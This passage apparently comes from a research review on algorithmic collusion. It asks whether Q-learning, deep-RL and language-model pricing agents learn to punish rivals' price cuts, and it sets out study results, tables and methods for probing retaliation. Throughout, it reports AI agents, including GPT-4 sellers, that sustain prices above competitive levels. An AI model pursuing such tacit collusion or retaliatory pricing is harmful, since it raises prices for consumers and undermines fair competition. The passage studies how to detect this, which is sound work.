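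On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so. The learned responses therefore did not protect high prices against every deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the agents had stopped exploring and never tried the deviations that would have been profitable.

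Calvano and colleagues' own figures look very different. In their main example, both agents played a best response on-path in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Agents very rarely played a best response in every state, including those off-path.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% measures the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy, and the 17.5% measures the gain from a whole new plan. If so, both figures could be right. If each period counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, a plan that gained 1% of the total value at every step would gain about 20% overall.

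Differences in training may also matter. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed number of steps, while Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs that way, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a large gap remained.

### Evidence for punishment in other markets

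In a later reply to critics, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirmed that Q-learning agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) provides some support, using a market where demand changes from period to period and the agents can see its current level. When the agents gave enough weight to future profits, every possible undercut, whatever its size, had an expected loss greater than its expected gain.

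Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic agents, which learn with neural networks and can choose any price within a range. After 50,000 periods of training, 36% of the forced one-period price cuts were unprofitable. Frick found punishment followed by recovery in all the runs where the cut was unprofitable. But this result covers only those selected runs, so it doesn't show how often training produces punishment.

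Frick's other checks are more informative. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable when repeated for five, and the exceptions gained only hundredths of a percent. In one run Frick examined closely, prices recovered after small deviations but settled near the competitive level after larger ones, so recovery was not automatic. Frick did not test the algorithms with new partners, but suggests doing so in future work.

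The learning algorithm can greatly affect whether sellers learn to punish price cuts. Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained sellers with deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network. Profits stayed above the competitive level, but the other seller lowered its price within five periods of a forced cut in only 2 of 50 runs.

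Results from simulated electricity markets are mixed too. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four power generators to bid in 18 versions of a market. They selected three versions for closer study and forced one generator in each to bid for short-term profit. In two versions, other generators lowered their bids and later raised them again, which made the deviation less profitable. The third showed no clear punishment.

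The researchers then retrained the agents with little memory and almost no weight on future profits. The punishment disappeared, but bids did not generally fall. Limits on how much power the lines could carry probably kept prices high by leaving some generators with little competition. So even where agents punish price cuts, this may not be the main cause of high prices.

### Language-model sellers

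Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pairs of GPT-4 agents also reached prices above the competitive level. They looked for punishment in the agents' normal play and found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. When the researchers replaced an agent's written plans with a warning about price wars, the agent raised its price slightly. This shows that the warning affected the agent's own price, but not that its rival would have retaliated against a cut.

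Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for retaliation directly. They copied a running market, including the agents' histories and random seeds, and forced a price cut in only one copy. They compared the response with that of a seller that maximises only current profit, because even such a seller lowers its price somewhat when its rival does. A response has to exceed this baseline to count as punishment.

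They trained a small language model against two kinds of scripted rival, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one typical pair trained against the first kind of rival and one successful pair trained against the second. The response is the other seller's price cut divided by the forced cut, and the gain is in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Rival in training | Price index | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
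|---|---|---|---|
| copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| often undercuts the agent | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The baseline response was 0.36. The two pairs charged almost the same prices, but only the second punished the cut. The first agent had learned not to undercut a rival that would retaliate, but had not learned to retaliate itself. Training against the undercutting rival produced effective punishment in only four of nine runs. In tests of pairs that kept prices high, cuts of up to 5% paid even though the other seller matched them, while cuts of 20% did not.

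GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, matched a 10% price cut almost exactly but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Written plans were a poor guide to behavior, as some other models wrote about price wars but never retaliated. Fish and colleagues had seen prices follow the rival's last price in normal play. Tran and Yu also found this pattern in an agent that had no reason to punish, because it was told to consider only the current period.

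Changing an agent's partner has produced less evidence about language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing models of different sizes did not by itself lower prices. Without forced price cuts, this result cannot show whether either model would punish the other for cutting its price.

Tran and Yu classify the Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' market as punishers, because they responded to the tested price cut by more than the baseline and the cut was unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso set a stricter standard, which requires the response to protect high prices against the best deviation. Most of the agents did not learn an effective punishment strategy by that standard, and the results with new partners suggest that what they learned was specific to the pair.

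### Choosing more than one probe

Suppose a seller and its rival have both been charging 1.925. The table shows the seller's next price under three simple strategies, the last of which is the equal-price rule described earlier.

| What the rival does | Always charge 1.925 | Copy the rival's last price | Charge 1.925 after equal prices, otherwise 1.473 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuts to 1.50 once | 1.925 | 1.50 | 1.473 |
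| cuts to 1.85 once | 1.925 | 1.85 | 1.473 |
| rises to 1.97 once | 1.925 | 1.97 | 1.473 |
| is replaced by a seller that always charges 1.70 | 1.925 | 1.70 | 1.473 |

A single cut to 1.50 rules out the first strategy but barely separates the other two. A smaller cut, a price rise or a new partner separates them clearly. To find out whether the response also makes deviating unprofitable, the investigator has to compare total profits. If the partner's policy is available, the investigator can calculate the best plan, as in the 225-state market. Otherwise, the investigator can try cuts of different sizes and lengths, but an untried plan may still be profitable.
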